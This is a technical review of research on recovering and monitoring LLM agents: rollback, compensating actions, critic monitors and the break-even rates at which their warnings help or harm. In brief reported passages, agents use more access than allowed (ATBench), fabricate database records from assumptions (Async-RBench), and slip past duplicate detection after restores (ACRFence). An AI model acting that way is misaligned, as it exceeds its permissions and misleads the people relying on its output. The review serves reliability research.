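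Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, also found that agents do best with both the restored state and the lessons. On simulated science experiments, their agent succeeded in 69.4% of tasks with rollback alone, 70.5% with lessons alone and 76.8% with both, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary agent with neither. A request from the agent triggers a review, in which a separate model call decides whether to roll back. The system also starts reviews itself, in case the agent does not notice that it is stuck.

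AgentRewind, by contrast, depends on an outside evaluator to detect a stalled run. The evaluator in these tests also gave the agent feedback on what was wrong, much like the named checks in Dubey's experiment. An agent working on a new problem may have no such evaluator.

### The cost of repeating work

Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time, steps or tokens, and they do not report how much of each the strategies used. Some of AgentRewind's advantage may therefore come from using more computation.

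In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used by similar choices. They interrupted 30 tasks with a temporary tool error late in the run, then compared four ways to recover. In this study, rollback repeats only the work since the user's latest message.

| Recovery | Correct, of 30 | Energy per run | Energy per correct run |
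|---|---|---|---|
| Start over | 28 | 1,711 J | 1,833 J |
| Resume with an error notice | 24 | 1,208 J | 1,510 J |
| Resume with the notice and the tools' current state | 26 | 1,337 J | 1,543 J |
| Roll back | 27 | 1,295 J | 1,439 J |

Resuming with only the error notice used the least energy per run, but rollback used the least per correct result because it succeeded more often. If a run has used energy S when it fails, and recovery uses R more and succeeds with probability p, the energy per correct result is (S + R)/p.

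This gives a rule for when to start over. Let E be the energy of a complete run, p_R and p_K the success rates of restarting and resuming, and Δ any energy that resuming uses beyond the unfinished work. Restarting is cheaper when

S < (p_R/p_K − 1)E + (p_R/p_K)Δ.

With success rates of 28/30 and 24/30 and no additional energy, this becomes S < E/6, so restarting would save energy only if the failure came in the first sixth of the run. In the experiments, restarting used 22% less energy per correct result than resuming when failures came early, but resuming used 24% less when they came late.

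These results may not carry over to AgentRewind. Panigrahy and colleagues studied temporary errors, which left the earlier work sound, whereas an agent usually rewinds because its own work has gone wrong. The differences in success also amount to only a few tasks out of 30.

### When to restart and when to stop trying

Agents that run for months also need a limit on how often they restart. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a language model write small agents for homes and factories, such as one that switches on a lamp when a camera detects a person. If one agent crashes, the system restarts only that agent and reloads its saved data. After several crashes in a row, the delay before each restart grows to minutes and eventually to an hour. The system keeps trying because the cause may be temporary, such as an outage in another service. If an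 agent's code fails to compile, the system reports the problem to the user instead of restarting the agent, because the same code would fail again.

In Kasnesis and colleagues' system, a language model rewrites an agent's code if the agent keeps raising errors while running. The new code is permanent, unlike Healer's repairs. In a demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counts people and divides the count by zero once it reaches ten. The agent crashed at ten, the model removed the division, and the count continued to 11 without a reset. The agent was running again but no longer did what the user had asked, and the paper states that a repair restores "liveness, not intent." It reports only this demonstration and gives no repair rates.

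### Effects that a rewind cannot undo

AgentRewind restores the files in one folder. It does not reverse network requests, changes in online services or the effects of programs running elsewhere. It also does not save a running program's memory, so a half-trained model that exists only in memory would be lost. If the folder is a Git repository, a rewind restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in the project's history.

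Restoring only the local files can make them inconsistent with remote data. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects an online database and writes a local report of its changes. Rewinding only the files would remove the report but leave the corrections in place. The paper's system restores files and running programs together, and reverses remote changes with compensating actions. For instance, before it changes a database row, it saves the old values so that it can write them back. In tests on system and database administration, the system added only 1% to 3% to the completion time.

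A compensating action often has to be prepared before the original action runs. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that a deleted database can't be rebuilt unless the system copied it first. Some actions can't be fully reversed, and the agent can only make partial amends, such as requesting a refund or correcting an email the customer has already read. The best protection is to delay such actions. In an example from *Atomix* (2026), an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, but holds back the confirmation email until the bookings are safe to finalise.

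Often the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, consider what happens when a request to create an invoice times out. The request may have failed, it may have succeeded, or it may still be in progress. Even if the agent looks for the invoice and finds none, it cannot safely resend the request, because the first one may still go through.

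If the system makes a payment and crashes before saving a checkpoint, it may pay twice, but if it saves first and crashes before paying, it may never pay. Changing when the checkpoint is saved therefore does not solve the problem, and *Safe to Resume?* (2026) recommends support from outside the agent, such as a lasting record of completed actions. Another option is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise and ignore a repeated request. The retry must use the same key, but *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents produce different tool calls after a restore, which can get past duplicate detection.

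Zhu and colleagues tested whether advice helps agents recover from such uncertainty. In 58 simulated cases, a safety check blocked any action that might cause a duplicate or another violation. Agents that received only the available evidence reached a confirmed, safe completion in nine cases. When a planning program also recommended the next action, they did so in 30, leaving 28 without a confirmed completion. The planner had complete information about the possible outcomes of each request and how long each could take, which real systems usually lack. If a service offers no reliable way to tell a pending action from a finished one, the agent may have to leave the task unresolved or hand it to a person.

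## When accurate warnings lower an agent's success rate

A rewind can rescue a failing run, but it can also disrupt a healthy one. In February 2026, Vasudev and colleagues tested a monitor that was very good at telling the two apart. Acting on its warnings usually lowered agents' success rates, in one case by about 26 percentage points on a set of questions.

### The break-even failure rate

Let p be the share of tasks that an agent fails without a monitor, r the recovery rate and d the disruption rate. Out of N tasks, the agent alone fails pN, and the monitor turns r·pN of these into successes. The agent alone succeeds on the other (1 − p)N, and the monitor turns d·(1 − p)N of these into failures. The change in the success rate is therefore

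Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This equals p(r + d) − d, so the monitor helps only if

p > d/(r + d).

In a small pilot on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated a failure rate of p = 0.89, a recovery rate of r = 0.12 and a disruption rate of d = 0.56. With these recovery and disruption rates, the monitor raises the success rate only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, of its tasks. The agent's 89% failure rate was above that threshold. Out of 100 tasks, the monitor would turn about 10.7 of the 89 failures into successes and about 6.2 of the 11 successes into failures, for a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only 70% of its tasks, the same recovery and disruption rates would have lowered its success rate by 8.4 points.

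When an agent rarely fails, a monitor can disrupt very few successful runs before it lowers the overall success rate. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a study of robots, includes a case with 124 successes for every failure. Turning 1% of those successes into failures would outweigh the gain from rescuing every failure.

Both r and d depend on how the agent reacts to warnings as well as on how accurate the warnings are. The recovery rate, r, is the share of failing runs that receive a warning, multiplied by the share of those that then succeed. The disruption rate, d, is the share of healthy runs that receive a warning, multiplied by the share of those that then fail. Suppose a monitor warns on 90% of failing runs and only 10% of healthy ones. If one in ten of the warned failing runs recovers and half of the warned healthy runs break, then r = 0.09 and d = 0.05. The monitor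 would then help only agents that fail more than about 36% of their tasks, and it would harm an agent that fails 30%.

### The critic and its interventions

The monitor in these experiments was a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that predicted whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 (random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1). When the predicted risk exceeded a threshold, normally 0.6, the system either rolled back the agent's last action or sent a warning. The warning asked the agent to reconsider but did not identify an error.

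The researchers tried each intervention with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated scores, adjusted to match observed failure rates. The agents used Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. Besides ALFWorld, the tests covered HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, and GAIA, a set of varied tasks for a general assistant. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

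| Benchmark and agent | No monitor | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld, GLM (rollback only) | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% |

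On HotPotQA, the best result for any agent was no change. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, but MiniMax's success rate fell by at least 30 points. Qwen already failed 81% of the GAIA tasks, and it still did worse with every variant. A high failure rate is therefore not enough for warnings to help, because the failure rate at which they start to help also changes with the task.

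The gains on ALFWorld were small. Qwen improved by 2.8 points (p = 0.014), but this was the best result among four main variants. If that p-value is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons raises it to about 0.056.

One run of Qwen on 100 HotPotQA questions shows how the losses arose. Without the critic, the agent answered 58 correctly. With it, the agent answered seven of the other 42 correctly but got 11 of the original 58 wrong. That makes r about 17%, d about 19% and the threshold about 53%, well above the agent's failure rate of 42%.

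The pooled counts reported for HotPotQA and GAIA do not fit the success rates. The counts are 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen, and 58 and 13 for GLM, which would mean both agents improved. The success rates for each run are safer evidence than the pooled values of r and d.

### Why MiniMax lost so much

After calibration, MiniMax received many more interventions than GLM. Calibration divided the critic's raw score, in log-odds, by a number fitted separately for each agent. For GLM this number was 8.81, so the critic's raw probability had to be above about 97% for the calibrated score to exceed the threshold of 0.6. GLM's interventions fell from 2.50 to 0.73 per task. For MiniMax the number was 1.05, which barely changed the scores, and the agent still received 2.71 interventions per task.

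This cannot be the whole explanation. With raw scores, GLM received 2.50 interventions per task, and with rollback its success rate on HotPotQA was the same as without the critic. Interruptions seem to harm GLM's performance much less.

The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. One intervention could lead to another until the agent ran out of steps. Qwen sometimes ran out of steps too. When asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*, it had the answer immediately, but the critic intervened. Qwen started a search, the critic intervened again, and Qwen used up its steps without answering.

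### Testing the cause of the harm

The researchers tried six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 with Qwen on HotPotQA to check whether a bad threshold had caused the losses. The best, 0.7, gave a success rate of 54%, still three percentage points below the unmonitored agent's. The rates did not rise or fall steadily with the threshold, which suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences.

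They then replaced the critic with simpler rules:

| When the system rolled back an action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At the critic's request, threshold 0.7 | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| At the critic's request, threshold 0.6 | 51.0% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |

At the usual threshold, the critic did only two points better than random interventions at the same rate. This difference is within the margin of error, so the experiment does not show whether the critic's predictions helped. But most of the harm appears to come from interrupting the agent at all, and using the critic to time the interruptions removed little of it.

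More informative feedback had mixed effects. Replacing the standard warning with a short explanation that the agent's own model wrote for the task raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached alone. The same change lowered MiniMax's success rate from 36.7% to 24.7%.

All the disruptions involved tasks that the agent had solved in its first two steps without intervention. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three interventions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, which counted as wrong. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend never intervening in the first two steps.

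This advice probably helps on easy questions, but it does not remove all the losses. When the system could intervene only after step 5, Qwen still scored four points below its unmonitored rate. The rule protected every answer Qwen found in the first two steps, so later interruptions or chance must account for the difference. On ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed the benefit. Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, the same as its rate without monitoring.

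### What perfect prediction would achieve

The researchers calculated the most that better predictions could add to the success rate by counting only the interventions on runs that would have failed, as if the critic raised no false alarms. They compared this upper bound with running the agent twice and always choosing the better result.

| Agent on HotPotQA | Alone | Perfect prediction | Better of two runs |
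|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

The last column also works as a resampling control. For both Qwen and MiniMax, starting again fixed more failures than intervening midway. Qwen failed 43% of tasks on its first attempt. A second attempt solved 11 percentage points of these, or 26% of its failures, while intervention rescued only 18%. For MiniMax, a second attempt solved 31% of failures and intervention rescued 11%.

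Choosing the better run requires a reliable way to compare finished answers, which the researchers did not have. In a small test on questions that only one of the two runs had answered correctly, a language model chose the right answer about half the time. Comparing programs is easier, because tests can often show which one works.

Low recovery rates may be typical of question answering, where a wrong answer often produces no error. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that received error messages and could try again. On a version of HotPotQA that requires searching, retrying rescued 24.2% of the failures that had left an error signal and only 1.5% of the others. A general warning likewise gives an agent little information to act on when there is no visible error.

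### Predicting whether an intervention will help

A critic's failure prediction does not show whether the agent can still be rescued. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and compared continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Changing the alarm threshold cannot separate these two groups because their risk scores are similar.

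The researchers then trained monitors on the same information but with different targets. They measured loss as how far the chosen option fell short of the best one, on a scale that counts success as 1 and failure as −1, minus costs. Training the monitor to predict the value of a handover instead of the risk of failure reduced the average loss from 0.51 to 0.09.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over whenever the monitor triggered a handover. A monitor based on failure risk handed over in 48% of runs, and 37% of tasks succeeded. A monitor trained on the outcomes of all three options handed over in 35% of runs, and 45% succeeded. When every task was handed over, only 40% succeeded. Switching to a stronger model is a much more powerful intervention than a warning, though, and the gain was far smaller on sets of maths and general questions, where the agent's own model only checked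 its answer.

### The pilot test before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a monitor. The agent attempts each task with and without the monitor, and the developer calculates p, r and d from the results. They advise using the monitor only if p exceeds d/(r + d) by a safety margin. If d is greater than r, the threshold is above 50%, and they recommend using the extra computation for several complete runs instead.

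The ALFWorld pilot correctly predicted an improvement but overestimated its size. It estimated a gain of 4.5 points for calibrated scores with rollback, but in the full test this variant gained 1.1 points with Qwen and 0.3 with GLM. The 2.8-point gain came from a different variant, which used raw scores and warnings.

Small pilots give uncertain estimates, especially of d when nearly every run fails and of r when few runs fail. At a failure rate of 89%, one pass through 50 tasks yields only five or six successes from which to estimate d.

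Random variation between runs can also distort the threshold. If the monitor does nothing, on average as many tasks will change from failure to success as from success to failure, so p·r = (1 − p)·d and the calculated threshold equals p. An agent with highly variable results can therefore appear close to the break-even point whatever the monitor does. Running the agent twice without the monitor would show how many changes happen by chance.

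Developers can also use pilots to choose between models. Jin and colleagues used 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark to decide which of two models to use for the rest. This gave better results at lower cost than always using the stronger model. Attempts to choose a model separately for each task did not beat a fixed choice.

### Whether the result carries over to coding agents

The experiments used two simple interventions, one small critic and tasks that involved little programming. A critic with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate than the small one, but the researchers did not test interventions triggered by it or by a leading model. They also tried 30 software issues, but the model had to write each repair in one attempt without tools. Its success rate was 10% without intervention, 7.8% with rollback and 10% with a warning. These results are weak evidence of how an agent that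 can run code and read the errors would perform. The researchers warn against using rates from question answering to predict results in coding.

Later studies of coding agents make it possible to calculate the same threshold. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor, HiSentinel, to inspect each action before it runs. HiSentinel can let the action through, send the agent a specific correction, or ask a person for missing information. The researchers compared it with a monitor of the same size using SWE-PRM, an earlier method that gives feedback every five steps. In the study that introduced Cadence, Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler monitor that gave advice every three steps.

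| Monitor | Failure rate alone | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | 70% | 8 of 35 (23%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 23% |
| SWE-PRM | 70% | 1 of 35 (3%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% |
| Advice every three steps | 52% | 24% of 155 | at most 12% of 145 | at most 33% |

With the same agent and the same 50 tasks, the HiSentinel monitor raised the number of solved tasks from 15 to 22, while the SWE-PRM monitor lowered it to 10. SWE-PRM intervened more often, 284 times compared with 242, but a review found that three of its interventions were beneficial, compared with 109 of HiSentinel's.

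These samples are small, however. In another experiment, the researchers changed how HiSentinel reused earlier computations. The change altered only a few of its decisions in a direct comparison, but the agent then solved 18 tasks instead of 22. The thresholds could easily be quite different in a larger test.

The evidence that trained critics can help with code is stronger. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics to identify errors and recommend a general direction without writing the code. On 500 software issues, the critics raised six agents' success rates by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Training mattered a lot. An untrained critic raised one agent's success rate only from 8.8% to 10.2%, while Claude Opus 4.6 in the same role raised it to 26.8%.

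The content of the advice probably explains part of the difference from Vasudev and colleagues' results. *RIPPLE* (2026) resumed coding runs from the same point with different critiques. A critique that diagnosed the problem and gave a direction raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points over no critique, while a generic one raised it by 2.2. A critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered the rate by 14.2 points and caused more passing tests to fail.

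Agents that already do well are still easier to harm. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that SWE-PRM-style feedback helped a weak coding agent but lowered the success rate of a strong one. Their own system stops a suspicious run and starts a new one, in which the agent can use or discard the old code changes. It raised one agent's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, even though it was set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting after the same alarms without the old changes gave 66.8%, so the luck of a second attempt accounted for almost none of the net gain.

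By the same condition, Dubey's repairs could only help, because d was zero. Wink's A/B test was positive, but Meta reported no task success rates, so nobody can calculate a threshold for it.

### When to stop repairing

The same trade-off arises when a system repairs one answer several times. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied loops in which one component checks an answer and another rewrites it. Both make mistakes, which the researchers describe with four rates:

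- ρ₀, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer
- ρ₁, the chance that it rejects a correct one
- α, the chance that a repair makes a wrong answer correct
- β, the chance that a repair makes a correct answer wrong

If a share Q of the answers is correct, the checker accepts a share A = Q(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − Q)ρ₀, where ρ₁ is the share of correct answers it rejects and ρ₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If these error rates are fixed and the checker is better than chance, A falls whenever Q falls. But repairs can make wrong answers more convincing, which raises ρ₀. Suppose Q falls from 70% to 25% and ρ₀ rises from 36% to 75%, while ρ₁ stays at 18%. The acceptance rate then rises from about 68% to 77%, although far fewer answers are correct.

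In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly worked out that a maths problem's answer was 75 dollars, but only four of eight checks accepted it. The repairer had received an altered copy of the problem, in which "every 10 minutes" had become "every 17 minutes", and changed the answer to 40 dollars. Six of the eight checks accepted the wrong answer.

The researchers deliberately altered the repairer's copy to create a "stress" setting. On 500 school maths problems, 70% of the first answers were correct. This fell to 25% after one compulsory repair and 12% after five. In 55% of the problems, a correct answer became wrong at some point, and 24% of these harmful repairs were accepted by a majority of checks.

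Wu and colleagues' stopping rule, VRR-Stop, estimates whether another repair is worthwhile:

1. The checker votes eight times on the current answer.
2. The system combines the votes with its earlier estimate to calculate b, the probability that the answer is correct.
3. It calculates the expected gain from another repair, G = (1 − b)α − bβ.
4. If G is positive, it repairs the answer and starts again. Otherwise it submits the answer.

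The system therefore stops once b reaches α/(α + β). This is equivalent to the earlier condition that a repair helps only if the chance that the answer is wrong, 1 − b, exceeds β/(α + β). In the stress setting, α was 0.32 and β was 0.786, so the system should stop once the answer has at least a 29% chance of being correct. With the measured rates and a starting probability of 70%, five favourable votes out of eight raise b to about 75%, and the system submits the answer. Four favourable votes lower b to about 27%, and the system attempts a repair. The rule would therefore also have sent the correct answer of 75 dollars for repair.

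| Method in the stress setting | Correct answers | Repairs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when most checks accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |

When the repairer was working from the wrong problem, VRR-Stop did 60.6 points better than always repairing five times, but that baseline is easy to beat in this setting. Its 2.2-point advantage over no repair could be due to chance. When the repairer had the right problem, five repairs raised the share of correct answers from 74.0% to 87.5%, while VRR-Stop sometimes stopped too soon and reached 84.5%.

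Even with an accurate checker, a bad repairer can lower an agent's success rate. On a set of harder maths problems, the checker accepted about 88% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. Five compulsory repairs reduced the share of correct answers from 79.8% to 15.0%, because each repair had a high chance of spoiling a correct answer. VRR-Stop kept the share at 79.8%, the same as with no repair.

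The rule can also fail badly if its estimates are wrong. It normally estimates the checker's error rates from patterns in repeated votes, without knowing which answers are correct. With Llama 3, the checker accepted correct and wrong answers almost equally often, so there was very little to learn from the votes. The system estimated that the checker rejected 8% of correct answers, when it actually rejected 61%. It therefore treated many correct answers as wrong and repaired them, and the share of correct answers fell from 80.3% to 22.3%.

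For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback called VRR-Guard, which keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only if a new one receives at least five more votes out of eight. The method needs no estimate of the error rates. With Llama, 79.3% of the final answers were correct, almost as many as without repair. When repairs work well, however, this caution misses some of the gains. With the right problem, VRR-Guard reached 81.0%, 6.5 points less than five compulsory repairs.

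## Delay, false alarms and missed failures across the cases

To predict whether a monitor will help, developers need to know how often and how soon it warns, and what the agent does next. The table shows which of these researchers have measured for eleven monitors. A dash means the published results give no figure. The table omits Healer and AgentRewind because a crash or an outside evaluator starts their repairs. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest monitor in the table, a group of small language models that score an agent's last three steps and end the run if it will probably fail.

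| Monitor | What it watches | Halts the action? | Repair | Delay | False alarms | Missed failures | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbodiedAct | MATLAB output and signals | yes | hot fix or new plan | – | – | – | yes |
| CoMind | output of a running cell | yes | agent writes a new cell | – | – | – | whole system only |
| LLMZero | training curves | yes | new settings from a checkpoint | check interval only | – | – | yes |
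| AgentSight | model messages, kernel events | no | none | overhead only | – | – | – |
| ActPlane | kernel events | under some rules | reason for the block | overhead only | yes | yes | yes |
| Wink | agent's history | no | written guidance | – | partly | – | – |
| Dubey's alarm | measurements of each step | between steps | retry or escalation | yes | yes | yes | 25 runs only |
| Dubey's checks | tool results, final answer | holds back the answer | rollback and retry | partly | yes | yes | yes |
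| CURA | behaviour of a desktop agent | between actions | correction or new plan | lead time only | yes | yes | yes |
| Vasudev and colleagues' critic | agent's steps | rollback undoes it | retry or warning | – | ranking only | ranking only | yes |
| StopLoss | last three steps | ends the run | none | remaining cost only | yes | yes | by replay |

The first three rows, which cover the systems that stop long-running programs, have the largest gaps. CURA has one of the most complete records, but its failures arose naturally and nobody marked where each one began, so Kumar and colleagues could measure the time from an alarm to the end of the run but not the delay between the fault and the alarm.

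### The four parts of delay

The delay between a fault and a change in the agent's behaviour consists of the time it takes for the fault to produce a visible sign, the monitor to reach a verdict, the action to stop, and the agent to respond. None of the studies in the table measures all four parts.

A faster detector cannot shorten the first part of the delay, which depends on the fault and the event source. In the spring example, the error begins with the first step, but the displacement takes about half a minute to reach ten times its starting value. Some runs end before enough evidence has built up to trigger the alarm. Dubey tried the statistical alarm on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group. Of its 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the start of the fault, and the alarm caught none of these. It caught about half of the 53 runs that continued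 for at least nine steps. Overall, it caught 4.8% of the failures, although its AUROC of 0.745 suggests a useful monitor.

The second part is the wait for the next check plus the time the check takes. If signs appear at random moments and checks come every T minutes, the average wait is T/2. Fang and colleagues set T to 15 minutes in LLMZero, which adds 7.5 minutes on average, plus a model call. This delay hardly matters in a training run that lasts for hours.

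A monitor that reads continuously avoids the wait, but it can fall behind. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) tested one with its framework AsyncLLM, which runs several copies of a model at once and lets them read each other's working memory. One copy checks each new piece of a log for important events while another reasons about earlier ones. In 34 tasks, the monitor had to identify problems such as memory leaks from a live log. The table gives the results with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A forward pass is one run through the model's network, shared by copies that run together.

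| Method | Correct, of 34 | Share of the log before the answer | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log, then answer | 21 | 100% | 8,452 |
| Read in order, with the option to answer early | 16 | 59% | 6,641 |
| Skip pieces that seem unimportant | 9 | 66% | 3,686 |
| AsyncLLM | 19 | 55% | 3,837 |

AsyncLLM answered a little over halfway through the log and solved only two fewer tasks than the method that waited for the end of the log. This result depended on an instruction to consider only resource problems and keep the reasoning short. Without it, the model generated long reasoning about unrelated issues and fell behind the log, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. The accuracy figures do not separate false alarms from missed problems.

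The third part of the delay, from verdict to halt, is zero for a blocking monitor because the action has not started. In EmbodiedAct, it can range from one simulation step to the full duration of a built-in function. According to Wang and colleagues, LivePlan blocks a proposed action only when it detects a severe problem, such as a loop. If the problem is minor, it lets the action finish and then adds advice.

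### Whether agents can use news that arrives while they work

The last part of the delay depends on the agent. In a simple first test, Yakushev and colleagues gave the agent a maths problem with one detail missing, then supplied the detail after a set number of reasoning steps. In a second test, they gave it an altered image that made the question impossible to answer correctly, then sent the right image and a notice of the change. The Qwen models could use both kinds of input without special training, but accuracy fell when the input came later. Some image corrections arrived after the agent had already answered.

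These conditions were favourable because the new input was always relevant and the agent had no files or other work to undo. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 200 tasks. A main agent delegates parts of a task to helper agents and keeps working while it waits for their reports. A report may contain an important correction, or it may be outdated or a duplicate, and the main agent has to work out which of its earlier work is still valid. The reports come from helpers, not monitors, but guidance from a monitor such as Wink can also arrive late or more than once.

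Each task has a hidden list of what the agent must change, keep, avoid and check again after the report. The score is

100 × (P + Q)/2,

where P is the average score on the items that apply and Q measures whether the final result is right. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly added two late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but did not check the revision. It therefore met two of the three items that applied, and the final proposal was right, so the score was 100 × (2/3 + 1)/2, or about 83.

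That run was unusually good. The nine agents' average scores ranged from 19.2 to 45.1, with Claude Sonnet 5 the highest. For three of the agents, the researchers also scored two comparisons. A program that carried out a known correct response scored 96 to 99, and a continuation that the model wrote without the report scored 4 to 16. The agents therefore made some use of the reports but missed much of what the reports required. They did worst with duplicate reports (8.6 on average) and failed helpers (12.2). These averages include zeros for runs that the agent ended before the report arrived, so they partly reflect how often agents stopped too early.

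Zeng and colleagues also ran the tasks with all reports arriving together at the end, and average task success was 29.7%, compared with 26.0% when reports arrived one at a time. The helpers ran separately in each condition, so chance affects each comparison, but all nine agents did worse when reports arrived one at a time. In one task, which required recovering records from an encrypted database log, two agents succeeded when the reports arrived together. When reports arrived one at a time, both opened the database before any report had arrived and then made up records from assumptions.

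Telling agents to rebuild their plans after every report raised the scores of the three agents tested by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and used 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers do not report whether the agents rebuilt their plans. With Wink, agents most often failed to recover because they ignored its guidance, so an earlier warning will not always make an agent respond sooner.

### False alarms in ordinary use

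The share of alarms that are right depends on how often the agent fails. If a monitor catches a share s of failing runs and wrongly flags a share f of healthy ones, that share is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

Dubey's statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. If 50 out of 1,000 runs failed, the monitor would catch 27 of the failures and raise about 162 false alarms, so one alarm in seven would be right. In Dubey's test, where almost half the runs failed, about three quarters of the alarms were right. CURA's alarm caught 42% of failures and flagged 6.6% of healthy runs, so about one in four of its alarms would be right at a failure rate of 5%.

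Most of a monitor's alarms can be correct simply because the agent fails often. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that reduces a run to movements between a few states and raises an alarm when the agent keeps going in cycles. On recorded runs of a coding agent, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. At a similar setting, the paper reports a "lift" of 1.02. If lift has its usual meaning, the share of correct alarms divided by the share of runs that failed, then about 84% of the runs failed. In that case, an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often, and the monitor must have flagged about 70% of the healthy runs. A stricter threshold gave no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. The paper recommends the stricter setting for automatic interventions and the looser one for alerting a person.

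False alarms also accumulate within a run. If each check independently raises a false alarm with probability a, the chance of at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Keeping this to 5% over 50 checks would require a rate of about 0.1% per check. Successive checks of the same run usually resemble each other, which makes the real chance of a false alarm in a run lower than the formula gives, but a developer should still set the threshold by the false-alarm rate per run.

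Liang and colleagues did this for StopLoss by using the highest score in each successful run. The threshold still did not transfer well between benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, StopLoss wrongly stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues, and 27.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. They suggest that a shift in the scores contributed, as did longer runs, which contain more checks.

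The shift probably mattered much more. StopLoss checks an agent at step 5 and every three steps after that. The median successful run had 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, enough for three checks on Verified and four on Pro. A 1.0% false-alarm rate over three checks is about 0.33% per check. At that rate, a run would need almost 100 checks to reach 27.8%, but the limit of 100 turns allows only about 32.

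A monitor that raises no false alarms in testing may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If it raises none in n healthy runs, the 95% upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For Dubey's checks on totals and coverage, this limit is about 4.6%. If their true rate were that high and 5% of runs failed, nearly half of their alarms would be false. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 healthy runs without a false alarm. Dubey's contract check meets this requirement, with none in 1,825.

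### Missed failures

To count missed failures, researchers need to know the outcomes of runs the monitor did not flag. Benchmarks provide those outcomes, but Meta had no such record for Wink. The share of failures missed also depends on the kind of failure. On ATBench, another outside collection, Dubey's alarm caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

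A monitor can have few false alarms because it rarely stops a run. On SWE-bench Verified, StopLoss wrongly stopped only three of Luna's 306 successful runs, but it caught six of the 119 failures. It stopped none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss caught 30 of Luna's 69 failures and wrongly stopped 40 of the 144 successful runs.

Liang and colleagues still count the Pro result as a saving, because total spending fell by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by 28%, which lowered the cost per solved task by 24%. This is a good trade for someone with an endless supply of similar tasks, but not for someone who needs each one solved. By the paper's formula, monitoring multiplies the cost per solved task by (1 − g + m)/(1 − r), where g is the share of the agent's running cost that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of that running cost, and r is the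 share of successes lost. The monitor therefore lowers this cost only if g > m + r.

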